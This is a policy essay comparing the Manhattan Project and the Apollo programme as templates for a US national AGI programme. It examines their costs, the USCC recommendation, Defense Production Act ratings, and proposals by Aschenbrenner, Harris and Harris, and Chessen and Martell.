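# A "Manhattan Project" or an "Apollo Programme" for Artificial General Intelligence: The American Debate and the Lessons of the Nuclear Era

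## The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme compared

Since late 2024, Americans have argued over whether the United States should run a national programme to build artificial general intelligence, and whether it should copy the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across essentially all cognitive tasks, though there is no agreed test for it. Frontier companies, the firms that train the most capable AI models, now do this work. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their main input is compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Their most valuable secret is their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

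Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that around 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington would be asking whether they needed an "AGI Manhattan Project". A body that advises Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, called for one in November 2024. Chessen and Martell (2025) replied in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that this would be a strategic mistake and that the Apollo programme was the better template. Chessen is a former diplomat who works at the research organisation RAND, and Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, so neither is hostile to the security establishment.

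Both camps take for granted an account of the two programmes that is broadly correct but wrong in several details, mostly about money.

### The bomb project

*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the Department of Energy's official history, begins in October 1939, when President Roosevelt heard of a letter from Albert Einstein. The letter warned that a chain reaction in uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible, and that Germany was probably supporting the research. Roosevelt set up a committee, but for two years the American effort stayed small and was run by scientists.

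Work on the bomb sped up after Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt approved building one in January 1942, and by May the scientists in charge had four candidate methods for making the explosive material. Three separated uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, from the nearly identical common form. The fourth used a reactor to make plutonium. Nobody could tell which would work, so the scientists recommended pursuing all four at once. That meant building very large factories in secret, and Roosevelt gave the construction to the Army Corps of Engineers, which set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942. A month later the Army put Colonel Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the Pentagon's construction, in command of the whole project, and soon made him a brigadier general. Above him, a small committee from the Army, the Navy and the government's wartime science office set policy.

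In November 1942 that committee dropped one of the four methods, the centrifuge, and moved the other three to full-scale plants without building pilot plants first. It did so before anyone had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago managed on 2 December. This was a crash programme in the sense that matters for the AI debate, meaning a large, fast, concentrated effort that accepts waste to reach a set goal sooner. The first electromagnetic separation plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, showed that waste when it started up late in 1943. Its vacuum tanks leaked, its magnet coils shorted out, and Groves had to shut the first unit down. Gosling blames these failures on the lack of a pilot plant. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets.

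Private companies built most of the project and ran much of it. Stone & Webster, a Boston engineering firm, designed and built the electromagnetic plant, and Tennessee Eastman operated it. The chemical company DuPont took on the plutonium work. Universities, chiefly Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley, supplied research, and the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. Gosling counts about 130,000 employees at the peak. Turnover was so high that far more people worked on the bomb at some point, some 500,000 according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, or almost 1% of the civilian labour force.

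The historian Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80% of the money went on the plants that produced uranium-235 and plutonium. Los Alamos, the focus of popular accounts, took about 4%. Nearly three-quarters of all spending went on construction rather than operation, and Wellerstein concludes that the project was arguably more industrial production than scientific research. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, made a similar point to Congress in 1945, saying that the bomb required scientists but that they could not have built it alone.

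The scientists tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The Army Air Forces dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan surrendered within days. The bombing of Hiroshima came a little over two and a half years after Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants at the end of 1942. The Army kept control of the nuclear programme until 1 January 1947, when the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over.

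### The Moon programme

Apollo also began with a foreign threat, but a visible one. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, and the United States responded by creating NASA, a civilian space agency. In April 1961 the Soviets put the first human into space. That same month, President Kennedy asked whether the country had a chance of beating them to the Moon or in some other space venture with "dramatic results". NASA could say yes quickly because it had been studying a crewed landing since 1959, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*

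Kennedy then went to Congress and asked for the money in public. He told members that the commitment would last many years and carry "very heavy costs", and that if they were not willing to bear them they should decide so at once, as quoted in The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*. Congress agreed, and James Webb, who ran NASA for most of the decade, maintained its support largely through his rapport with key members and with Lyndon Johnson, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. NASA's annual budget went from $500 million in 1960 to $5.2 billion in 1965.

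Companies also did most of the work on Apollo. North American Aviation built the command module, Grumman the lunar module, and Boeing and others the stages of the Saturn V rocket. The workforce in those years included more than 34,000 NASA employees and 375,000 contractors, or about eleven contractors for each employee, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia.

Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, eight years after Congress first funded the programme. Five more landings followed, the last in December 1972. NASA wrote in its budget proposal of 1973 that the programme had accomplished its planned objectives and needed no funding for fiscal 1974.

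### Money and the four criteria

The usual source for comparing the two programmes is *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a paper for Congress by Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service. Stine was writing about energy, not AI. Some policymakers wanted a "Manhattan Project" for energy, and she compared the two programmes with the government's energy research since the oil shocks of the 1970s, which most observers thought less successful.

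| | Manhattan Project (1942–46) | Apollo (1960–73) | Energy research (1974–2008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost, 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion | $118 billion |
| Fiscal years | 5 | 14 | 35 |
| Average per year, 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion | $3 billion |
| Share of federal outlays in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

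Funding is the first of her four criteria. Energy research cost more in total than either the bomb or the Moon landing, but the money was spread thinly over 35 years, while the other two each got a short, steep surge. The table also shows why shares of the federal budget can mislead. Peak spending on the bomb and on Apollo was equal relative to the size of the economy. Apollo's share of the budget was more than twice as large only because the wartime budget was very large.

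Her second criterion is the perceived threat. In 1943 the public knew nothing of a German bomb, but it supported the war, and the project benefited from that support. In the 1960s the public knew about Soviet rockets and feared falling behind. It never saw high oil prices as a comparable threat, even when President Carter called the energy effort the "moral equivalent of war".

Stine also calls the goals of both programmes "clear and singular". The Manhattan Project was to build a bomb, and Apollo was to land Americans on the Moon and bring them home. This slightly oversimplifies Apollo, since her own paper lists five official goals, including "preeminence in space". But only the landing had an endpoint that anyone could see, and it set the schedule. The goals of energy policy, by contrast, were a secure supply, commercial viability and a cleaner environment, which sometimes conflicted.

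The last criterion is the customer. In both historical programmes the government commissioned the technology and used it, so success did not depend on commercial demand. A new energy technology has to find private buyers, and research that ignores them can produce something that works in the laboratory but does not sell.

AGI fits these criteria unevenly. Those who want a programme see China as the rival, but there is no agreed test for AGI and so no obvious end point. Chessen and Martell expect it to be a general-purpose technology, with uses throughout the economy. Most of its users would then be private. In its goal and customers, AGI therefore looks more like energy than like the bomb or the Moon landing, which is a problem for people who offer Apollo as the obvious alternative.

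A recurring error is to treat the two programmes' peak spending, about 0.4% of GDP, as their annual spending. Chessen and Martell write that both consumed about that much "annually", which they equate with $100 billion today, but Stine's figure is for the peak year only. The bomb project cost about $2.2 billion in the money of the time, an average of $440 million a year, while Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts spending at $100 million a month by mid-1944, a rate of $1.2 billion a year. Apollo averaged just under $1.4 billion a year, against $3.0 billion in fiscal 1966. In each case the average was roughly half the peak or less, so a projection of $100 billion a year for five years is about double what the history supports. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* correctly uses the figure as a peak and arrives at about $122 billion for a single year.

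The second slip concerns the year in which Manhattan Project spending peaked. Stine's note to her table puts the peak in 1946, while Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts it in 1944, though both draw on the same official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. The use of fiscal years could explain the difference, since fiscal year 1946 began in July 1945 and included the last weeks of the war, but it would not make 1946 the peak. By Brookings' count, the project had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, which leaves only about $0.3 billion of Stine's total for all of 1946. More than nine-tenths of that $1.89 billion had been spent by August 1945. However the months are grouped, spending after the war never came near the rate of mid-1944.

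Stine's own percentages also fit 1944 better than the "1946" given in the note. If a sum is 1.0% of federal outlays and 0.4% of GDP, outlays must be about 40% of GDP, a level that fits the United States at war. Defence alone took more than 40% of GDP in 1943 and 1944, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020). The U.S. government's *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2001, Historical Tables* puts federal investment in physical assets at 70.7% of outlays and 30.9% of GDP for fiscal 1943, which implies total outlays near 44% of GDP. The ratio fell steeply as the country demobilised, so "1946" is probably a mistake, though the percentages beside it look sound.

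Apollo's peak is easier to date, since Stine and The Planetary Society both put it in 1966. Estimates of its total cost depend on what they include. Stine gives $19.4 billion in the money of the time and The Planetary Society $25.8 billion, of which $5.2 billion is ground facilities, salaries and overhead. The Society's headline figure of $309 billion in 2025 dollars also relies on a special price index for aerospace projects, so it is not directly comparable with Stine's $98 billion. Some large figures quoted for Apollo cover NASA as a whole, whose spending Epoch AI puts at about 0.8% of GDP at its height.

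### What the two programmes shared, and what divided them

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme have more in common than the current debate suggests. Each had one buyer, the federal government, which could pay for speed whether or not anyone else wanted the product. Each relied on private contractors for most of the labour, while a small public body made the main decisions. Each had a rival, Germany for the Manhattan Project and the Soviet Union for Apollo. Both lost their funding quickly once they had achieved their goals.

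Apollo's spending peaked three years before the first landing, and the Manhattan Project's about a year before the first test. The Planetary Society describes this as the normal curve for a large development project, in which designing and building the machinery is the expensive part and costs fall as work moves into production and operations. Such a programme suits a task that ends, but it is harder to see how it would suit a technology that companies improve every few months and that has no final version.

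The most obvious difference is that the Manhattan Project was secret. Most of the people at Oak Ridge and the other sites did not know what they were making, and many found out from radio reports of the bombing of Hiroshima. Congressional leaders approved the money knowing almost nothing about what it was for. Gosling acknowledges how much the secrecy irritated the scientists but still calls it a "blessing in disguise", because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. Soviet intelligence nevertheless had sources inside the project. Kennedy announced Apollo's goal and cost before the work began, and NASA had to defend its budget publicly every year.

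The two programmes also differed in leadership, with an Army general running the Manhattan Project and civilian administrators running Apollo. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* credits the Army with building the secret towns, guarding the sites and creating the conditions in which the scientists could work, and proposes that it do something similar for AI. But the government chose military command for reasons specific to 1942, when the project needed security and someone who could build huge plants quickly, and the Corps of Engineers offered both. After the war, Congress transferred the same plants and laboratories to civilians.

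The results of the two projects were used very differently. In his April 1945 *Memorandum* to Secretary of War Stimson, Groves wrote that the bomb should help decide the war and save American lives, and that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead. By Gosling's figures, the two bombs had killed about 210,000 people by the start of 1946. Apollo brought home astronauts, lunar samples and considerable prestige, and Chessen and Martell add that it produced guidance and propulsion techniques with both civilian and military uses. They are right that the contrast is stark, but Apollo was also an instrument of national rivalry. Its wider benefits were by-products, since Stine found that its technology, like the bomb's, was primarily for the government's own use.

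### The two models

In the AI debate, people usually use the two names to mean something simpler than the historical programmes. The Manhattan Project was spread across dozens of companies and universities, and the Apollo programme had one central agency, one customer and one overriding goal. The features now associated with each name also need not occur together, since a programme could be public and military, or civilian and secret. From here on, the terms have fixed meanings, and "the Manhattan Project" and "the Apollo programme" refer only to the historical programmes.

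A national programme on the Manhattan model is secret, centralised, led by the security state (the armed forces and the intelligence agencies) and aimed at one capability. One on the Apollo model is public, civilian-led, spread across industry and universities, and meant to benefit society widely.

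## What a "Manhattan Project" for AGI would consist of

The official proposal that brought the name into Washington politics hardly describes a Manhattan-model programme by that definition. The proposal, about 130 words long, is the first recommendation in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of economic relations with China. Two longer plans, one by Leopold Aschenbrenner and one by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, go much further, and people who argue about an "AGI Manhattan Project" often have those in mind.

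### The commission's recommendation

The commission wants Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It suggests that Congress authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Since Congress normally votes funds a year at a time, this would give a company planning a large data centre a buyer it could count on for longer. The commission also suggests that Congress direct the Secretary of Defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest US defence priority rating. It offers these actions as examples, but published no others and gave no budget, deadline or lead agency.

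The goal is unclear too. The commission defines AGI as AI that is "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, then adds that it "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". AGI usually means AI that matches people, while the second description is closer to superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. An official running the programme could not tell from this definition which of the two counted as success.

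All 12 commissioners voted for the report and counted this among the ten most important of its 32 recommendations. That shows bipartisan support, although they voted on the whole report of nearly 800 pages, not on this paragraph alone.

### How a DX rating works

The rating comes from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Its first title allows the president to make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Commerce Department runs the system, which has two levels. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *11.603 Procedures* (2026), orders rated DO go ahead of unrated orders, and orders rated DX go ahead of both. The Defense Logistics Agency reserves DX for programmes of the "highest national urgency",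 which need explicit approval from the Secretary of Defense (now called the Secretary of War).

Suppose the Energy Department wanted processors and transformers for a government AI data centre. The Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security would first have to determine in writing that the programme served national defence. The department would also need written permission to use the rating, since no agency or company may award one to itself. To count as rated, each order would need the rating, a delivery date, a signature and a certification statement. The supplier would have ten working days to accept or reject a DX order in writing. If it could not meet the delivery date, it would have to offer the earliest date it could. It could also extend the priority down the supply chain by putting the same rating on its orders to subcontractors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense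 Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024) sets out these rules, which bind every company physically in the United States, including foreign-owned ones.

A rating gives an order priority but does not increase supply. It also has no force outside the United States, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Processing DPAS Rated Orders Flowchart* (2025) states. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so a DX order could require a chip designer in California to serve the government first, but could not require the Taiwanese factory to serve that designer first. Rating the whole "ecosystem" would also defeat part of the rating's purpose, because all DX orders rank equally. AI orders would again compete with one another, and with orders from the weapons programmes that already held the rating.

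The Defense Production Act is running on short extensions. It lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies cannot issue new rated contracts during a lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* gives the next expiry date as 30 September 2026, but a stopgap funding measure then moved it to 11 December, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. A programme that relied on DX ratings would need Congress to keep renewing the Act.

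### Thin evidence, and a commissioner's defence

The policy writer Dean Ball responded the week the commission published, in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*. He noted that a DX rating does not let the government seize private assets. (The 1950 Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953.) He still thought the proposal came close to command and control over the AI industry, because the government would be first in line for every processor Nvidia sells, for computing capacity already installed in American data centres, and for the models themselves. This is a broad reading, since a rating takes effect only through an order that an agency places and pays for. But with open-ended funding, which Ball thought could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, an agency could place many orders.

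His main complaint was that the commission had not argued for any of this. He found the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" nowhere else in the report, even though its third chapter covers competition with China in AI at length. The wording also struck him as out of place. In his copy, AGI would "usurp the sharpest human minds", where the executive summary has "surpass". He concluded that some commissioners had probably inserted the recommendation as a trial balloon. He also listed practical questions that it left open, such as who would lead the programme, whether the top companies would merge, who would choose between their technical approaches, and whether their many foreign employees could take part.

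The evidence on China was no better. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but the report contains no evidence of this. It describes China's wish to lead the world in AI and withstand American export controls, which a government can want without trying to build AGI. China may still have been racing, but the commission proposed a race to Congress without evidence that one was under way. The report also contains careless errors, including references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

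Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, defended it in an interview with Axios in February 2025. He said that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. He did not claim to know of a Chinese AGI programme. This is an argument for insurance, which can be worth buying without proof of a race, depending on the price. The commission never estimated what the project would cost.

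Kuiken said that the programme would have to consist of contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. The Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project, he added, "were all contracts with industry". Companies did do most of the work, but Kuiken left out that the government was their only customer. DuPont could not sell its plutonium to anyone else. An AI company with a federal contract could presumably keep selling its models to anyone unless the contract prevented it, and the commission did not say whether contracts should prevent this. Kuiken's description fits a secret programme about as well as the public, civilian one that Chessen and Martell prefer.

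When Axios asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". His answer is about who should have AGI, and it does not help if nobody can control the technology.

### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, five months before the commission's report, contains a much more complete version of the idea. It describes "The Project", in which the leading companies merge and their researchers move to a guarded site. Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast.

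His forecast starts with AI outperforming people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and AI agents starting to automate software engineering and other office work by 2027 or 2028. As this happened, scientists, executives and officials would gradually agree that AGI was close. He compares this shift to the response to the physicist Leo Szilard, whose early warnings about an atomic bomb met with disbelief until experiments won other scientists over. A frightening event would then speed this up, such as AI helping novices make biological weapons, AI hacking critical systems on its own, or the discovery that Chinese intelligence had penetrated the leading American companies.

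In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and the government would act late and all at once. He compares this to the spring of 2020, when within a few weeks the country went from largely ignoring Covid to shutting down, and Congress approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP.

He thinks the government's relationship with the AI companies would be like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He does not expect nationalisation, though he does not rule it out. The cloud providers, the AI companies and the government would form a joint venture, and the companies would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge into it. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. Between late 2026 and 2028, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location while contractors built a trillion-dollar computing cluster. By 2028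 or 2029 AI would be rapidly automating AI research, and superintelligence would follow by 2030.

Aschenbrenner gives several reasons why the government would not leave AGI development to the companies. They could not protect their model weights from Chinese spies, which he considers almost sufficient reason by itself. He also expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon in existence, at least at first, and no democracy would want a company's chief executive in command of it. Competition would tempt companies to neglect safety, whereas a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to be more careful, for example by delaying a training run by three months because safety tests looked ambiguous. Once superintelligence existed, only a government could defend the country against new weapons and stop hostile states and terrorists from building their own superintelligence.

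Even this plan differs from the wartime project. Aschenbrenner would not keep the project secret from Congress this time, and suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. Allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would take part. Companies could develop civilian products once the initial danger had passed, as Boeing used what it learned from bombers to build the 707 airliner. He calls the arrangement "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction, since private companies may make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one.

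The argument is weakest in moving from "militarily decisive" to "run by the state". Armed forces cannot function without electricity, jet engines or computers, yet governments mostly buy them. They guard the last stages of production, such as the design of a particular bomber, and leave the underlying industry in private hands. Ball makes a similar comparison, asking how wise a "Manhattan Project" for electricity would sound. Aschenbrenner is right if AGI can be used as a weapon with little adaptation. If an army first has to combine AGI with its own data and equipment, the army can keep those secret and buy the AI like any other customer.

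### The forecast in late 2026

As of December 2026, the period in which Aschenbrenner expected the project to start has just begun. The question he predicted came up early. The commission raised it in November 2024, and by February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. She finds comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons throughout government rhetoric. Aschenbrenner's essay did much to popularise the idea.

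The security state has also become involved, though not in the way he described. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum in a dispute over how the government could use its AI. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), written for the Associated Press, explains how the 1950 Defense Production Act came into the dispute. The Pentagon was acting as a customer trying to dictate terms to one supplier, not as a partner in a joint venture. The administration's other uses of the law have been more ordinary. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that it was spending a $1 billion fund on projects such as a gas pipeline ($42 million) and upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants (up to $425 million).

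The frontier companies have not merged. When Gibbons wrote in September 2026, each chief executive was still deciding which of their company's models to release. Some of the pressure for a state takeover now comes from the left. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the government to seize the companies, partly because they are becoming embedded in the security state.

Aschenbrenner's forecast runs until the end of 2028, so it has not failed. But he expected advances in AI capabilities to lead to a government takeover, and the advances have come roughly when he predicted without one. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, for example. Either a takeover will require a bigger shock than he thought, or the link between capable AI and state control is weaker than he thought. His forecast is hard to test because he predicts that the state will be heavily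 involved "in one form or another", and a few large defence contracts might satisfy that.

### "America's Superintelligence Project"

Aschenbrenner left the organisation of the project as "a story for another day". Harris and Harris (2025) try to work it out in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They spent a year on the work and interviewed more than 100 people, including researchers at the leading companies, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. Most of their sources are anonymous, and they redacted many passages on attacks and countermeasures, so readers have to take much of it on trust.

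On ownership, they conclude that if a single department oversaw the project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure, security and nuclear non-proliferation. But most of the specialists they consulted, including some inside government, thought the state would be bad at running such a project from day to day because frontier AI moves too fast. The department would therefore supervise the project and closely monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command, while the companies built the models in a public-private partnership.

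Harris and Harris depart furthest from the wartime pattern in their funding plan. The large cloud companies were expecting to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, most of it for AI, which Harris and Harris put at almost 20% of federal discretionary spending. That is more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for a peak year on the Manhattan Project's scale, so private investment had already exceeded the wartime scale before any national programme began. Harris and Harris would keep that money coming by letting investors profit from any models the project could safely sell. The state would pay for security, research on controlling AI, and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. They want Congress to provide this as "no-year" money, which an agency can carry over from one fiscal year to the next, so that budget disputes cannot halt the work.

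They also give up on hiding the project, because everyone they asked agreed that its energy use would make it visible to China from the start. Spreading the computers over several states would not help, because the links between sites would be too vulnerable. The project could still try to protect its methods, its model weights and the data centres themselves. They want new data centres on remote sites, staffed by vetted contractors, because the teams studying existing ones had so far concluded that those could not be made secure enough.

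The most aggressive part of the plan is its order of work, in which the United States would actively delay China's progress, secure its own research against theft, and only then push ahead towards superintelligence. Harris and Harris admit that offensive operations against Chinese AI projects could lead to escalation, but argue that China would probably respond to an American superintelligence anyway, whoever built it. They also want the project to be able to stop, and write that better intelligence on China could give the United States the option, which it now lacks, of not building superintelligence if it looks uncontrollable.

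### How the plans compare

| | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Situational Awareness | Harris and Harris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Not mentioned | Guarded site and vetted staff, but Congress informed | Existence visible; weights, methods and operations secret |
| Ownership | Not mentioned; companies presumably stay private | Joint venture, with nationalisation possible | Public-private partnership with returns for investors |
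| Command | Left to the executive branch | Government chain of command, key officials confirmed by the Senate | Energy Department supervises, with checks modelled on nuclear command |
| Aim | AGI before China | Superintelligence, at first mainly for defence | A lasting lead over China, then controlled superintelligence |
| Role of firms | Contractors | Merge into one national effort | Build and run the models |

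The commission's text clearly contains only one of the four features of the Manhattan model, the single aim. It gives the Secretary of Defense a role, but only in approving a purchasing priority. It contains nothing about secrecy, a central laboratory, a merger or military command. Without its title, it would read as a large procurement programme. Aschenbrenner's proposal is much closer to the model, and Harris and Harris's falls somewhere between, with wartime security but commercial funding.

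The name still matters, because Chinese officials who read that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win a race may not take this to mean multiyear contracts.

### The case for the Manhattan model

The argument for going further than the commission starts from who controls frontier AI now. Gibbons compares the heads of frontier companies with the president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. A released model does harm more slowly and through other people's misuse, but in both cases one person can make a decision that might hurt millions, and voters can remove only the president. Aschenbrenner adds that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for hundreds of years, while the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is probably thinking of OpenAI, whose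 board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, only for him to return within days.

The state has its clearest advantage in security. Harris and Harris took former special forces operators to inspect a working AI data centre. The operators found that an attack costing no more than $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months. The simplest versions of the attack had a cheap fix that nobody had installed. The government employs people who have carried out such attacks, which companies usually do not. It can also vet staff, guard buildings and warn of foreign operations that a company would never hear about.

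The government can also fund projects before any private investor would, as it did in 1942 with plants that used unproven technology. A merged AI project could pool the chips now divided among competing companies, and its orders would take priority. It could fund several technical approaches at once, as the Army did with uranium and plutonium.

A single project appeals to people who worry about safety because it would have no domestic competitors and could therefore slow down when test results looked bad. But the project would exist to stay ahead of China, so every month spent on caution would reduce the lead that justified building it. The officials deciding whether to wait would also be responsible for keeping that lead.

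The argument about voters has a similar tension. Harris and Harris want the project to answer to elected representatives, but they accept that security would require the group in control to stay small. If the project succeeded, "a small handful of people" would control the most powerful technology ever created. They therefore want checks in place before the AI exists, because the people in control might later be powerful enough to refuse them.

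## The case for an Apollo-style programme and the example of the Genesis Mission

Chessen and Martell object to leaving AGI to so few people. They write that democracy depends on "the diffusion of power", and that secret, centralised development would concentrate it. They still want the government involved, and in April 2025, while the Trump administration was trying to shrink the federal government, they proposed a national effort modelled on Apollo. Its goal would be trustworthy AGI that reflects American values, benefits Americans broadly, and strengthens national and economic security.

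### The argument

Their case against the Manhattan model has four premises, some of them about history and some about AI.

1. AGI will be a general-purpose technology and not a "wonder weapon" that gives its owner a decisive advantage merely by existing. This is a forecast about AI. Chessen and Martell accept that AGI will be critical to defence, but they think the country that applies it best across society will gain most.
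2. Secret, military and centralised development would destroy public trust, and people adopt only technology they trust. The evidence here is historical, since they rely on nuclear power, which they believe lost public trust partly through its association with the bomb. That AI would go the same way is a prediction.
3. A militarised race would favour China. This combines a claim about AI, that progress takes huge investments in compute and electricity, with a claim about recent Chinese construction. Chessen and Martell cite plans for 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035, and annual growth in power generation five times America's. They think American export controls on chips help, but that China can partly make up for them by using more of its older chips and using all its chips more efficiently.
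4. The knowledge needed to build advanced AI has already spread, so locking it up would probably fail and would slow American work. This is a claim about AI's recent history. It starts in 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models.

They conclude that a public programme involving the whole of society would do better than a secret one.

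Someone could accept all four premises against the Manhattan model and still decide that the government should run no programme. The case for copying Apollo depends on a further historical claim, that Apollo's openness spread skills and technology well beyond NASA. Chessen and Martell mention its technological spin-offs, the later growth of a commercial launch industry, and scholarships that brought thousands of students into science. Martell's mother took a mathematics degree in 1962 on one of these scholarships.

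### The seven parts of the programme

| Part | What the government would do |
|---|---|
| Diffusion (the spread of AI into everyday use) | Expand AI education, open advice offices for small businesses, and build shared tools for particular industries |
| Civilian uses | Coordinate and fund work on teaching, health care, public services and cyber defence, which states and civil society groups would adapt locally |
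| Research beyond current methods | Fund technical approaches that companies neglect |
| Safety and security | Pay for safety research, test models for national security threats, and help companies protect them from theft |
| Data | Build a national data infrastructure, with federal rules in place of a patchwork of state ones |
| Energy | Invest in new generating capacity, especially nuclear fission, and use AI to improve power plants and the grid |
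| Diplomacy | Present AGI as a peaceful scientific project and try to prevent escalation with China |

Chessen and Martell put diffusion first because they follow the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a country's technological power depends mainly on how widely it uses new technology. They would model their advice offices on the agricultural extension service, through which American universities have taught farmers new methods for more than a century. A small manufacturer with no AI specialist could presumably go to one of these offices for help choosing and installing a system.

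The research money would reduce the risk of China surprising the United States with a different approach that works better, since private investment goes overwhelmingly into transformers and into products that generate text and images. The data programme would also fill a gap left by companies, which have trained their models mostly on text. Chessen and Martell want the government to collect data from robots and other machines that act in the physical world, and structured records of how experts solve difficult problems in practice.

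Two parts of the programme are hard to reconcile with its premises. If China is better at building power stations and data centres, an American programme that invests heavily in energy is competing where China is strongest. Chessen and Martell could answer that the country needs the electricity whichever approach it takes, and that under theirs the outcome would depend less on who builds the most. They also want to protect models from theft, although they think AI knowledge has spread irreversibly. These positions are consistent if the knowledge that has spread concerns general methods and the protection is for the weights of particular models, but they do not draw this distinction.

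### Who would build AGI, and who would own it

The government could carry out all seven parts without training a frontier model. Chessen and Martell want federal money for research that might lead to better AGI, but they do not say who would build it, own it, or decide when to release it. They also name no lead agency and set no budget or deadline.

Judging by their figures, they seem to expect companies to build the models. They write that training one model could cost $100 billion by 2027, the same amount they give for a year of a programme on Apollo's scale. A government that trained its own frontier models could therefore spend a full year's budget on one model and have nothing left for schools, power stations or safety research.

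If a private company owns AGI, it can set the price and choose its customers, and a network of advice offices would help small firms buy its product. NASA did not have this problem, because it bought the lunar modules and decided where they went. The government could deal with it through contracts, regulation or a share of the profits, but Chessen and Martell discuss none of these, which is a large gap in a plan whose goals include benefiting Americans broadly.

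### An "Operation Warp Speed" for AI

Operation Warp Speed, a more recent programme, is one possible model for ownership, in which companies made Covid-19 vaccines and the federal government bought them. In 2020 the government backed several competing companies while they were still developing their vaccines, and ordered doses before anyone knew which ones would work.

The economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye called for something similar in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). His target is a step before AGI called AIR-10, an AI that automates AI research and makes ten years of progress in one. The government would define AIR-10 and set the tests for it. It would also fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups, coordinate compute and infrastructure, protect the work from foreign spies, form partnerships with allies, and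 manage what the public learns.

Laye leaves out the advance purchase orders, which were central to Warp Speed. They would be harder to write for AI because nobody has a test for AIR-10 equivalent to the clinical trials in which vaccine makers had to show a regulator that their products were safe and effective. This is presumably why Laye makes definitions and benchmarks the government's first task. Advance orders work by persuading companies to take risks they would otherwise avoid, but the frontier companies are already spending enormous sums without them. Such orders might suit products with few private buyers, such as tools for controlling AI or securing data centres.

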